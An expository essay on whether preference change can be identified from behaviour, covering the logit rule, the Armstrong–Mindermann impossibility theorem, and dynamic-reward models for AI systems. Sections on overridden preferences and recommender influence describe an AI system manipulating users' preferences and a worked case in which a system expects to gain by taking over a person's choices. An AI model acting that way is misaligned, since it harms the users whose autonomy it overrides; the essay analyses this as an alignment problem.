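# The limits of identifying preference change from observed behaviour

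## Five explanations for one change in behaviour

Economists and machine-learning researchers usually infer what people want from what people choose, because choices, unlike wants, can be observed directly. This inference is harder when choices change over time. A person who starts to choose differently may have come to want something else, or may have learned a new fact, picked up a skill, stopped paying attention, or varied for no reason. Identifying preference change means working out which of these happened, and recognising the cases in which no record of behaviour, however long, would be enough to tell.

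Suppose a video service repeatedly offers a viewer a choice between a short clip and a documentary. She picks the clip 30% of the time in the first month, 45% in the second and 60% in the third. Does she now like clips more than she did at the start?

Her values may have changed, so that she now values clips more, relative to documentaries, than she did before. Perhaps only her beliefs changed, and she has a higher opinion of the clips on offer but still wants the same things from an evening. She may have learned to use the service better, so that she now finds the good clips and skips the bad ones. She may have become less rational, meaning only that her choices follow her own valuations less closely than before, perhaps because she is tired. Or the change may be noise, such as stray taps or chance variation in a small sample.

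### The choice rule

Comparing these explanations requires a model of how wants turn into choices. A reward function represents what a person wants by giving outcomes or actions numerical scores. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it could face. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of two fields that infer preferences from sequences of choices, represents a policy as a probability for each available action in each state. The viewer faces only one situation, so her policy in the first month is a single probability, 0.30. The planner is the rule, rational or not, that turns her reward function into that policy. Noise is whatever makes a person with the same wants choose differently in the same situation on different occasions.

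For a choice between two options, a standard planner is the logit rule:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−beta × D))

Here P is the probability that she picks the clip, and D is the value of the clip to her minus the value of the documentary. Beta is her choice sensitivity, meaning how strongly her choices follow differences in value. If D is 1, she picks the clip 73% of the time when beta is 1 and 95% of the time when beta is 3. When beta is zero, she picks each option half the time, and as beta grows, the probability that she picks the better option approaches 100%. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) counts this range among the rule's practical merits. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) lists the rule, under the name Boltzmann rationality, among the most common models for inferring a reward function from a policy.

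The same beta can have different causes. Rawat and Rust derive the logit rule from a chooser who makes no mistakes. Each time she chooses, every option has its usual value plus a momentary shock, such as a headache or a friend's recommendation, which the viewer feels but the observer cannot see. She takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks follow the extreme-value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the observer sees choices that follow the logit rule exactly, and a low beta means large shocks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions another interpretation, in which people must spend energy to find out which option is better, so a low beta means little effort. A careful viewer with changeable moods and a careless viewer with steady moods can therefore produce the same 30%.

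### Fitting the three months

Solving the rule for beta × D gives the logarithm of P/(1 − P), which is −0.85, −0.20 and 0.41 for the three months. Each explanation has to reproduce these values.

The first explanation is that the viewer's values changed. If beta is fixed at 1, D itself moves from −0.85 to −0.20 to 0.41, and a viewer who preferred documentaries comes to mildly prefer clips. This is value change in the strict sense, meaning that the reward function itself changes, rather than the beliefs, planner or noise. A person's preference dynamics are the rule by which their reward function changes over time, including under somebody else's influence. For this viewer, a crude candidate for that rule is that each month on the service adds a little over 0.6 to D.

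Setting beta to 1 is only a choice of unit. If beta were 2, every D would be half as large and the predictions would not change. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake looks exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake.

Her beliefs could also change while her tastes stay constant. Suppose a documentary is worth 2 to her, a good clip 3 and a bad clip 0, and let q be her estimate of the chance that the next clip will be good. Then D = 3q − 2. If q rises from 0.38 to 0.60 to 0.80, the rule gives 30%, 45% and 60%. The fit is as good as before, although her reward function has not changed.

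We can also keep q at 0.38 and raise the worth of a good clip from 3 to 4.7 to 6.3. This gives the same percentages, because only the product of the chance and the worth enters the sum. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) shows more generally that if the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world, even a complete list of someone's preferences among gambles on those states does not reveal how likely they think each state is.

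Learning can explain the change with the same numbers as the belief explanation, but here the viewer's belief changes because she has become better at choosing clips. Suppose she has worked out which channels suit her and which thumbnails are misleading. The share of good clips among those she opens then really does rise from 0.38 to 0.80, and she knows it. An advertisement could have produced the same belief without improving her choices. When she learns, each clip she watches is evidence about the next. Rawat and Rust describe this kind of learning by doing as the gradual updating of a person's beliefs about what each option will yield, with a gambler facing several slot machines of unknown odds as the classic example. If learning is the cause, the change should depend on her experience of clips rather than on how much time has passed, but three monthly percentages cannot separate the two.

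Falling choice sensitivity is a worse explanation. If D stays at −0.85, so that she still prefers documentaries, and beta drops from 1 to 0.24, the clip rate rises to 45%. Tiredness would therefore explain the second month. It cannot explain the third month's rate of 60%, because the rate only approaches 50% as beta falls towards zero. Reaching 60% would take a beta of −0.48, which would mean that she tends to choose what she values less.

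If she sometimes lapses and picks at random, the clip rate still cannot exceed 50%. Suppose she tosses a coin on some occasions and otherwise chooses as she did in the first month. The clip rate is then 0.30 plus 0.20 times the share of occasions on which she lapses. Lapses on three-quarters of occasions would give the second month's 45%, but no share gives the third month's 60%. A different kind of lapse could still explain both months. If the service starts the clip by default whenever she fails to choose, lapses on 21% of occasions produce the second month's rate and lapses on 43% produce the third month's.

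| Explanation | What changes | 30% | 45% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values | D, with beta at 1 | −0.85 | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| Beliefs | Believed chance q of a good clip | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Learning | Actual share of good clips among those she opens | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Rationality | beta, with D at −0.85 | 1 | 0.24 | none (would need −0.48) |
| Noise, coin-toss lapses | Share of lapses | 0 | 0.75 | none (would need 1.50) |
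| Noise, lapses that start the clip | Share of lapses | 0 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

So behaviour can refute an explanation, provided the explanation is specific enough to rule out some behaviour. The viewer's behaviour in the third month refutes the hypothesis that she was tired and her tastes stayed constant. Several other explanations remain, along with any number of mixtures. For example, q might rise to 0.60 and stay there while the documentary loses 0.61 of its value to her. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a model of people who learn from shared information. Some records of choice contradict the model, but every record that fits it also fits a version in which what they are learning about never changes. No record can test whether they revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence.

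The refutations depend on restricting which planners are allowed. A negative beta is absurd as a description of fatigue, but it still defines a planner, so anyone who allows every possible planner must allow that one. Without some such restriction, an impossibility theorem rules out identifying preferences from behaviour, even for people whose preferences never change.

### Too little data and the wrong kind of data

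Econometricians call two explanations observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the many meanings of "identification" in economics, Lewbel (2018) calls something identifiable if unlimited data of the type available, together with the model's assumptions, would determine it uniquely.

With unlimited data of the present type, we would know that the viewer's clip rates are exactly 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60. We could then identify D under the logit rule if we knew that beta was 1 and that there were no lapses. If beta were instead an unknown positive number, we could not identify the size of D, but we would know that it was negative in the first two months and positive in the third. Lewbel calls such partial knowledge set identification. We still could not tell from the sign whether her tastes or her beliefs had changed, because D contains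 both.

In theory, a narrow question about the viewer can be answerable even when her whole mind cannot be reconstructed. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics entry *identification*, call a function of a model's parameters identifiable when all observationally equivalent versions of the model give it the same value. "Did her values change?" is a function of the parameters with two possible answers. It is not identifiable here, because the answer is yes in the first row of the table and no in the second, and both rows fit the record exactly.

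More data of the same type can rule out luck as an explanation. If the viewer made 20 choices a month, the percentages would stand for 6, 9 and 12 clips. By a standard chi-squared test, a viewer with a constant 45% rate would produce counts at least this uneven about one time in six, so these counts would be weak evidence of a change. With 200 choices a month, the same percentages would all but rule out a constant rate. But more data of this type cannot separate a rise in q from a rise in the worth of a clip, which would still fit equally well after a million choices. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) makes the general point that further sampling under the same observation scheme never distinguishes explanations that imply the same distribution of data.

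Data from another environment can help. Rawat and Rust point out that reward functions that are equivalent in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. Suppose 38% of the clips have been good all along, and the service starts showing that figure beside each one. If the viewer had merely become too optimistic, and she trusts the figure, her clip rate should fall back to 30%. If she had known the figure from the start and her taste for clips had grown, her clip rate should stay at 60%.

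All this matters when the video service runs on an AI system and somebody has to judge whether the system changed what its viewers want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a recommender trained to maximise engagement over time can gain by shifting users towards states in which they are easier to engage. They concede that current methods of learning rewards from behaviour pick up a person's whole cognitive state, meaning everything inside a person that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including preferences, beliefs and moods. They call disentangling these very challenging. Practice is often less cautious. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, computes "preference drift" from shifts in the categories people choose, variation in their average ratings and the share of items new to them, and concludes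 that preference evolution is a dominant pattern. The label may be harmless for predicting the next purchase, but a reader with constant tastes who never buys the same book twice would get the highest possible novelty score. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, model preferences and beliefs separately and propose a cap on how far a system may move the preferences. Since nobody observes preferences directly, they suggest comparing the choices that different preference states would produce in a fixed decision context. For the viewer, that context would have to include her beliefs about the clips, which are as hidden as her tastes. If it left them out, a cap or penalty on the change from 30% to 60% would treat a system that gave her accurate news about better clips exactly like one that had cultivated a taste for them.

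## The impossibility theorem for fixed preferences

The viewer's behaviour in the third month ruled out tiredness as an explanation only because the logit rule does not allow a negative beta. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that, without such a restriction on the planner, even an observer with perfect data on a person's behaviour could infer nothing about what that person wants.

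The theorem assumes conditions that favour the observer. He knows how the person's environment works and knows her policy π completely, so watching her for longer would teach him nothing. Her planner p turns her reward function R, with scores between −1 and 1, into that policy, so p(R) = π. The observer has to find the right decomposition, meaning the right pair of planner and reward function among those that produce π.

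The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

So knowing π rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that yields π for at least one reward function remains possible. Using probabilities doesn't close this gap. To work out how likely π is if she wants R, the observer has to average over planners, weighting each by its prior probability, and the observer cannot get those prior probabilities from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is do not imply what ought to be. The comparison fits best when the observer is trying to decide which of her choices count as mistakes.

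### Five accounts of one routine

Suppose the viewer has settled into watching a documentary every Sunday and clips on the other six evenings. A sensible explanation is that she would like a documentary every evening but is tired, so she chooses whatever is shortest except on Sundays.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate decompositions that fit this routine and any other. The first combines a reward of zero for everything with an "indifferent" planner, which returns her actual policy whatever the rewards are. The second combines a "greedy" planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else. The third combines a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward with a reward function that gives -1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, so she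 always does what she wants least.

Negating both the planner p and the reward function R in the sensible account also leaves the policy π unchanged. Let −p be the planner that maps each reward function to the policy p produces for its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

| Decomposition | What she wants | How she chooses | Mistakes per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible, (p, R) | Documentaries | Best option on Sundays, shortest on other days | 6 |
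| Sensible, reversed, (−p, −R) | No documentaries | Worst option on Sundays, shortest on other days | 1 |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Follows her routine regardless | 0 |
| Greedy planner | Exactly what she does | Best immediate option | 0 |
| Greedy planner, reversed | The opposite of what she does | Worst immediate option | 7 |

All five accounts predict the same behaviour every evening, but the right help depends on which one is true. A helper should hide the clips under the first account, cancel Sunday's documentary under the second, and reverse her whole week under the last.

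The helper also cannot avoid large regret by choosing a cautious policy. His regret is the difference between the reward the best policy would get under her true reward function and the reward his own policy gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which covers agents that receive false reward signals. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which his regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have.

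The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image. Suppose the helper picks one programme a day for the viewer for a week, and either documentaries are worth 1 and clips 0, or the reverse. If he shows k documentaries, he loses 7 − k in the first case and k in the second. The losses add to 7, so one of them must be at least 3.5, half of the worst possible loss. He cannot tell from her routine which case he is in, because both reward functions are compatible with it. This is a bound on the worst case. A helper with good grounds for thinking one case more likely could expect to do better, but those grounds would have to come from something other than her behaviour.

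### Why simplicity does not help

Most of these accounts look contrived, and the usual way to exclude contrived explanations is to prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. By this measure, the degenerate decompositions are among the simplest.

To see why, take the shortest program that encodes a decomposition of her policy π. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π. A short extra instruction turns π into either the indifferent planner, which follows π whatever the rewards are, or the greedy planner's reward function, which gives 1 for following π. The zero reward and the greedy planner need very little code, so each degenerate decomposition is at most slightly longer than the shortest one. The pair (−p, −R) is about as complex as (p, R) because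 it adds only two changes of sign.

These two results depend on the programming language. In a language designed for the purpose, the code for the sensible decomposition could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language reasonable if such conversions add at most c to a program's length, for some intuitively small c. They prove that, in a reasonable language, the three degenerate decompositions are within c of the minimum length, and (p, R) and (−p, −R) are within c of each other.

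Even a small c could matter to an observer who bases prior probabilities on program length. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation ten bits shorter than another is about a thousand times as likely a priori. But the proof gives no reason to expect the sensible explanation to be shorter than its reverse, since an instruction to pick the lowest score is as short as an instruction to pick the highest.

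Other definitions of simplicity do not obviously do better. Counting running time as well as length does not penalize the indifferent planner, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate decompositions. But Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could then use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in any proportion.

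They also conjecture that the sensible decomposition is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and give three arguments for this. First, human biases are intricate. Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include such details. Second, people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves when somebody rephrases the question, so settling on one decomposition takes information that the policy does not contain. Third, centuries of attempts to find a simple rule for inferring what people want from their behaviour have failed.

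The first argument is incomplete, because a policy shaped by intricate biases is itself intricate. The laws of physics are complicated too, and simplicity is still a useful guide to them. The argument also has to show how much complexity the sensible decomposition adds to that of the policy, which only the other two arguments address. If something like a planner and a reward function generates people's behaviour, the shortest program for that behaviour might contain them, and the sensible decomposition would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

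That would refute the conjecture, but simplicity would still not work as a test. A preference for short programs would no longer count against the sensible account, but it would not favour that account over the degenerate ones or over its own reverse.

### Ambiguity when the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour, had an ambiguity problem long before this theorem. The older ambiguities are milder and arise even when the observer knows the planner.

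Ng and Russell, who introduced the field's basic problem, noted that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. A reward of zero for everything, for example, makes every policy optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the remaining ambiguity into two kinds. "Representational" ambiguity exists because multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, changes no choice in any environment. "Experimental" ambiguity arises when behaviour in one environment doesn't include the choices that would distinguish between reward functions. Someone who always walks to x by the shortest route may care only about x, or may also like y, which lies on the way.

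Observing a person in more environments can remove experimental ambiguity. Amin and Singh consider an experimenter who can design any environment for a person who always chooses optimally. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst, then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until they reveal the state's value. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states. About 20 would place 100 states to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze. With rewards of up to 10 per square, the best estimate from a single maze was still off by more than 5.

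Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward function in a single environment for several known planners. For someone who follows the logit rule with a known beta, two kinds of change to the reward function do not affect behaviour. The first, "potential shaping", assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to the next step. Any amount added on entering a state is cancelled on leaving it, so no route becomes more attractive relative to the others. The second moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 produce the same behaviour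 as 2 and 2.

This ambiguity is harmless to a helper who only wants the best policy in the same environment, but it can matter in a different one. If the odds of the two outcomes become 90 to 10, the first version of the action is worth 3.6 and the second is still worth 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on outcomes as well as actions, the learned rewards can be wrong by any amount for actions whose outcome odds change between environments.

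Even so, an observer who knows the planner can't mistake a person's preferences for their opposite, unless she is indifferent between all her options. If the planner is unknown, he can make that mistake no matter how many environments he tries, because the indifferent planner and −p can both return her actual policy in every environment.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a way to act when more than one reward function fits the data. Most existing methods pick one of these functions arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit. They call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is small, the observer can proceed without knowing the true reward function. But if the observer allows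 every planner, every reward function fits, and the worst-case loss is at least half the maximum, by the bound from Everitt and colleagues.

### What people assume about each other

People work out what others want all the time, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this as an objection to the theorem. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond favouring simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. These normative assumptions concern what a person is likely to value or what counts as an error on her part. Agreement between people is evidence that they share such assumptions, but not that the assumptions are correct. In appendices, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch one possible source of these assumptions, the agent's internal algorithm, and model a person whose preferences someone has overridden.

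Irrationality does not by itself prevent an observer from inferring a person's preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole with a reward on either side of it. A rational person walks away whatever the rewards are, and so reveals nothing about them, while an over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. An observer who knows about the optimism therefore learns more from the over-optimistic person than from the rational one.

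Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases and rewards together. They accepted the theorem and asked how little they had to assume to get around it. Assuming that people plan the same way across similar tasks is not enough, since a planner that minimises the negative of the true reward also behaves consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the rewards in some of the tasks.

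Shah and colleagues tested each method on simulated agents in small mazes. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, with or without random errors. The researchers scored each method by the true reward a perfect planner would collect if it pursued the inferred rewards.

| How the method obtained a planner | Average share of maximum reward |
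|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed the logit rule | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned it jointly with the rewards, starting near optimal | 85–86% |
| Learned it jointly with the rewards, without that start | −4% to 3% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem. When the agent was a perfect planner, joint learning without the near-optimal start predicted 72% of its moves in rearranged mazes, compared with 64% with that start, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. When this method trained the planner and rewards simultaneously, its average score was also the same for every type of agent, as one would expect if its planner had learned to ignore the rewards, as the indifferent planner does.

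The successful rows are weaker evidence about people. Most of the simulated agents were close to optimal, so the assumption that made joint learning work was true of them. Shah and colleagues also doubt that people have the same biases in every task. The neural network was an imperfect planner. For a perfectly rational agent, the networks recovered about 87% of the maximum reward, while an exact planning model recovered 98%. But the exact model recovered only 9% when the agent followed the logit rule, so exact planning helped little when the assumption about the agent was wrong.

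Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also accept the theorem, but they limit it to observers who learn the planner and the reward function at the same time from a single stream of data. It does not apply to observers who take a model of the planner from elsewhere, such as psychology. Skalse and Abate expect every such model to be at least partly wrong, since building a complete one would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science. The practical question is how wrong the model can be before the inferred wants become misleading. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which inaccurate models of the planner led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

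## The theorem extended to preferences that change over time

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem for a person with one policy and one reward function. Someone whose preferences change may have a different policy every month, but these changes do not help an observer identify those preferences. The extension below follows from the theorem, though Armstrong and Mindermann do not state it.

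Suppose the observer knows the viewer's complete policy at each of T dates, π₁ to π_T. To explain her history, he needs a planner p_t and a reward function R_t for each date t, such that p_t(R_t) = π_t.

He can start from any sequence of reward functions. At each date t, the indifferent planner that returns π_t maps the reward function for that date to her policy. Every history of her values therefore fits her behaviour, including one in which they never changed and one in which they reversed every month.

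He can also hold the planner constant. If she is greedy throughout, she does exactly what she wants at each date, so every change in her behaviour is a change in her preferences.

If neither the planner nor the reward function depends on the date, together they produce only one policy, so two different policies prove that at least one of them changed. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that their set-up allows a state to include the person's whole history. An evening after a viewer has watched forty clips is then a different state from an evening after she has watched none, and the T policies become a single policy that covers all these states. The original theorem applies directly to that policy, so one planner and one reward function, fixed from the start, fit everything she does. Some explanations of this kind are sensible. For example, a viewer who has always wanted variety will choose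 differently depending on what she has just watched.

Constant behaviour does not show that a person's values have stayed constant, either. If her planner and reward function both reverse between two dates, the reversals cancel and her policy stays the same.

Experiments have the same problem. Suppose a video service assigns viewers at random to two versions of its recommendations, and those with the new version choose more clips. The experiment shows that the new version changed their choices. But the observer can still assume any preference dynamics, including a rule under which recommendations never affect anyone's reward function, and find planners that reproduce the result. Without some restriction on planners, he can't learn from the experiment how the recommendations affect what viewers want.

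### The smallest case

Two options and two dates are enough to show the difficulty. The viewer picks a documentary at the first date and a clip at the second. At each date, her reward function gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other, and her planner is either greedy (she takes the option she favours) or anti-greedy (she takes the other one). Four combinations of reward functions and planners across the two dates fit her choices.

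| What she favours | Planner at date 1 | Planner at date 2 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries, then clips | Greedy | Greedy | Values |
| Clips, then documentaries | Anti-greedy | Anti-greedy | Values, in the opposite direction |
| Documentaries throughout | Greedy | Anti-greedy | Planner |
| Clips throughout | Anti-greedy | Greedy | Planner |

With only two options, an anti-greedy planner can represent anything that makes the viewer choose the one she values less. If she has favoured documentaries throughout, she may have fallen into a habit of watching clips that she can't break. If she has favoured clips throughout, she may have watched documentaries at first because she felt she ought to, then stopped making the effort.

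Each explanation contains exactly one change, so preferring fewer changes doesn't help the observer choose. He doesn't know the direction of her values, since reversing every planner and reward function in one explanation gives another that fits equally well. He also doesn't know whether her values or her planner changed. If he learns that she was greedy at the first date, he can rule out two explanations, but he still can't tell whether she came to favour clips or stopped acting on her taste for documentaries.

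He can use prior probabilities to settle the matter, but then those priors determine the answer. Suppose he thinks that her values change between the two dates with probability v, and that her planner changes independently with probability w. After seeing her choices, he should put the odds that her values changed at v(1 − w) to w(1 − v). These odds are 11 to 1 in favour of changed values if v is 10% and w is 1%, and 11 to 1 against if the two numbers are swapped.

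An observer can't use a count of explanations to decide whether the preference or the planner changed, because the count depends on which planners he allows. A planner here is a rule for turning "favours documentaries" or "favours clips" into a choice. If he allows only the greedy and anti-greedy planners, four explanations contain a single change, and the planner changed in two of them. If he also allows "always the documentary" and "always the clip", the same observations have ten such explanations, and the planner changed in eight.

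### Overridden preferences

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related case in which an AI system causes the change. They make two copies of every state in the person's environment, labelled 0 and 1. In the 0 copy she follows her ordinary policy. In the 1 copy she follows a policy the system has imposed on her, which is the best policy for some reward function. The system acts only once, at the start, when it either leaves her alone or picks the reward function and puts her in the 1 copy. The methods they have in mind range from manipulative advertising to drugs and coercive brain surgery.

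The argument combines two planners with two reward functions. Under the rational planner, she pursues her reward function in both copies. Under the overridden planner, she does so in the 0 copy but follows the imposed policy in the 1 copy, whatever her reward function is. Her original reward function ignores the label, while the "twisted" one matches the original in the 0 copy and the system's choice in the 1 copy. Three of the four combinations fit her behaviour, the exception being the rational planner with the original reward function.

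| Planner | Reward function | What happened to her |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Twisted | Her values changed, and she acts on the new ones |
| Overridden | Twisted | She lost control, but the imposed policy happens to suit her new values |
| Overridden | Original | Her values are unchanged, and the system makes her act against them |
| Rational | Original | Ruled out, since she would behave the same way in both copies |

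The model assumes that she was rational before the system intervened, which removes doubt about the direction of her original values. This assumption does not settle whether the system changed her values or her ability to act on them, which somebody accusing the system of manipulation would need to know.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test based on regret. A system overrides a viewer's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her own policy scores badly by that function. Suppose a documentary is originally worth 1 to her and a clip 0, and the system makes her watch a clip instead of a documentary each day for a week. By her original reward function, she loses 7. By a twisted function that gives clips 1 and documentaries 0 after the intervention, she loses nothing. The test is meant to distinguish manipulative advertisements from informative ones, but an observer can apply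 it only after deciding which reward function is hers.

The test also lacks a neutral starting point. If the system could make her more rational but leaves her as she is, her regret is high, so the test counts this as overriding too. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

Uncertainty about her values can give the system a reason to intervene. Suppose she originally values documentaries at 0.6 and clips at 0.59, and the system assigns a 5% probability to the twisted reward function. If it leaves her alone, it expects 0.6 an evening. If it makes her watch clips, and picks a reward function that gives clips the maximum score of 1, it expects 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59, or about 0.61. If she is less than fully rational to begin with, the system can always gain by taking over, because it could at least impose the best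 policy for her original reward function.

### Decision processes with changing rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann's planners describe how a person acts. Carroll and colleagues address a different question, which is how an AI system should act towards a person whose evaluations change. Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five components:

- a set S of states of the outside world
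- a set Θ of cognitive states that the person can be in
- a set A of actions available to the AI system
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ and next cognitive state θ′, given the current ones and the system's action
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state θ, which scores the step from s to s′ as the person would evaluate it in that cognitive state.

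The transition function includes how the person's preferences change and how the system influences that change. An ordinary Markov decision process is the special case with only one cognitive state. With several cognitive states, the person may evaluate the same step differently in each. Carroll and colleagues call a process normatively ambiguous if no policy for the system is optimal under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

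One of their examples is a variant of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot make soup together. In addition to the game's own score, the person gets θ points for each onion she puts in the pot and 1 − θ for each plate she serves. She comes to like whatever she does, so each onion moves θ halfway towards 1 and each plate halves it. A soup takes three onions and one plate. If she starts at θ = 0, the onions raise θ to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, and the plate lowers it to about 0.44.

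How much she enjoyed making the soup, apart from the game's score, depends on which preferences are used to measure it. The work was worth 1 point under her initial preferences, all of it from the plate, 1.375 if each task is valued by her preferences when she does it, and 1.875 under her final preferences. The robot can influence which tasks she does, for example by blocking the plates, so it matters which total it tries to maximise.

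Choosing between such totals means choosing a utility function U(ξ), where ξ is the whole trajectory of states, cognitive states and actions. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once U is chosen, an ordinary Markov decision process with a single fixed reward function has exactly the same optimal policies as the original process with changing preferences. In their construction, each state contains the entire history so far, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals U(ξ). Every trajectory then gets the same total in both processes, so the same policies are optimal. Some utility functions need less history. For example, if U evaluates each step by the person's preferences at the time, adding her current cognitive state to the state is enough.

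So whether a model contains changing rewards depends partly on how we write it. The robot should do the same thing whether we model the cook's tastes as changing or use the version in which no reward function changes. As Carroll and colleagues stress, the construction does not help anyone choose U. Adding θ to the state and using one reward function for everything does not help either, because this assumes that her preferences at each moment should count at that moment, or else leaves the choice open. A person may also care how others treat her in cognitive states she isn't in now. For instance, she may not want to be manipulated even if she would later be happy about it.

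The model also takes the reward functions as given, so the problem of inferring them remains. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ as whatever a state-of-the-art reward-learning method would produce when applied to a person in cognitive state θ. If that method assumes the wrong planner, a change in her planner can appear as a change in her rewards. They accept this because they doubt that anyone could recover a person's "true reward function", either by correcting for all her biases or by questioning her under ideal conditions. For example, they find it debatable whether someone who no longer wants breakfast because she has just eaten it has a new reward function.

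### What remains ambiguous when the planner is known

When the planner is known, a constant reward function no longer fits every history. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) presents a classic test of whether one fixed utility function can explain a series of purchases by a shopper who always spends her whole budget on the basket she values most.

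Suppose an apple costs 1 and a pear 2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for 5. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one pear, again for 5. In each week the other week's basket would have cost only 4. If she prefers more fruit to less, a fixed utility function would have to rank each basket above the other, which is an impossible cycle. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that some fixed utility function fits any set of purchases without such a cycle, so cycles are the only evidence against a fixed utility function that purchases can provide.

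An observer who is certain that the shopper maximises her utility can conclude from the cycle that her tastes changed. Krishnamurthy instead holds the utility function fixed and tests whether the agent, in his main example an adversary's radar, is maximising anything. A cycle then means that it is not. The same purchases can support either conclusion, depending on what the observer assumes. A series without cycles doesn't prove that tastes were constant, since changing tastes could also have produced it.

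Present choices often affect which choices come later, and this brings back some of the ambiguity. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a person who follows the logit rule with beta equal to 1 and takes future rewards into account. An equation from earlier work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch gives every reward function that fits her policy:

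r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

Here π_t(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s at date t, γ is the discount as before, and E is an average over the states s′ that may come next. ν_t(s) is the total value to her of being in state s at date t, including what may follow. The observer knows π but not ν. Any ν that is zero after the last date fits the observed behaviour, so the ambiguity is again potential shaping, now with a separate unknown number for each state at each date.

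These unknown numbers don't affect the comparison when the viewer faces the same situation every time, because they raise or lower the values of the clip and the documentary equally. Her three monthly rates then determine the difference in value between the two, and the observer can conclude that her values changed.

Suppose that a viewer's choice on Monday affects her options on Tuesday. On Monday she is equally likely to watch a clip or the first episode of a series, and she doesn't discount the next day. She may like both equally and not care whether she is in the middle of a series on Tuesday. Alternatively, being in the middle of a series on Tuesday may be worth 2 to her, in which case the first episode must be worth 2 less to her than the clip. She behaves the same way on both days in either case, so an observer who compares Monday's rewards with Tuesday's is comparing numbers that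 he partly chose himself.

### Priors on how preferences change

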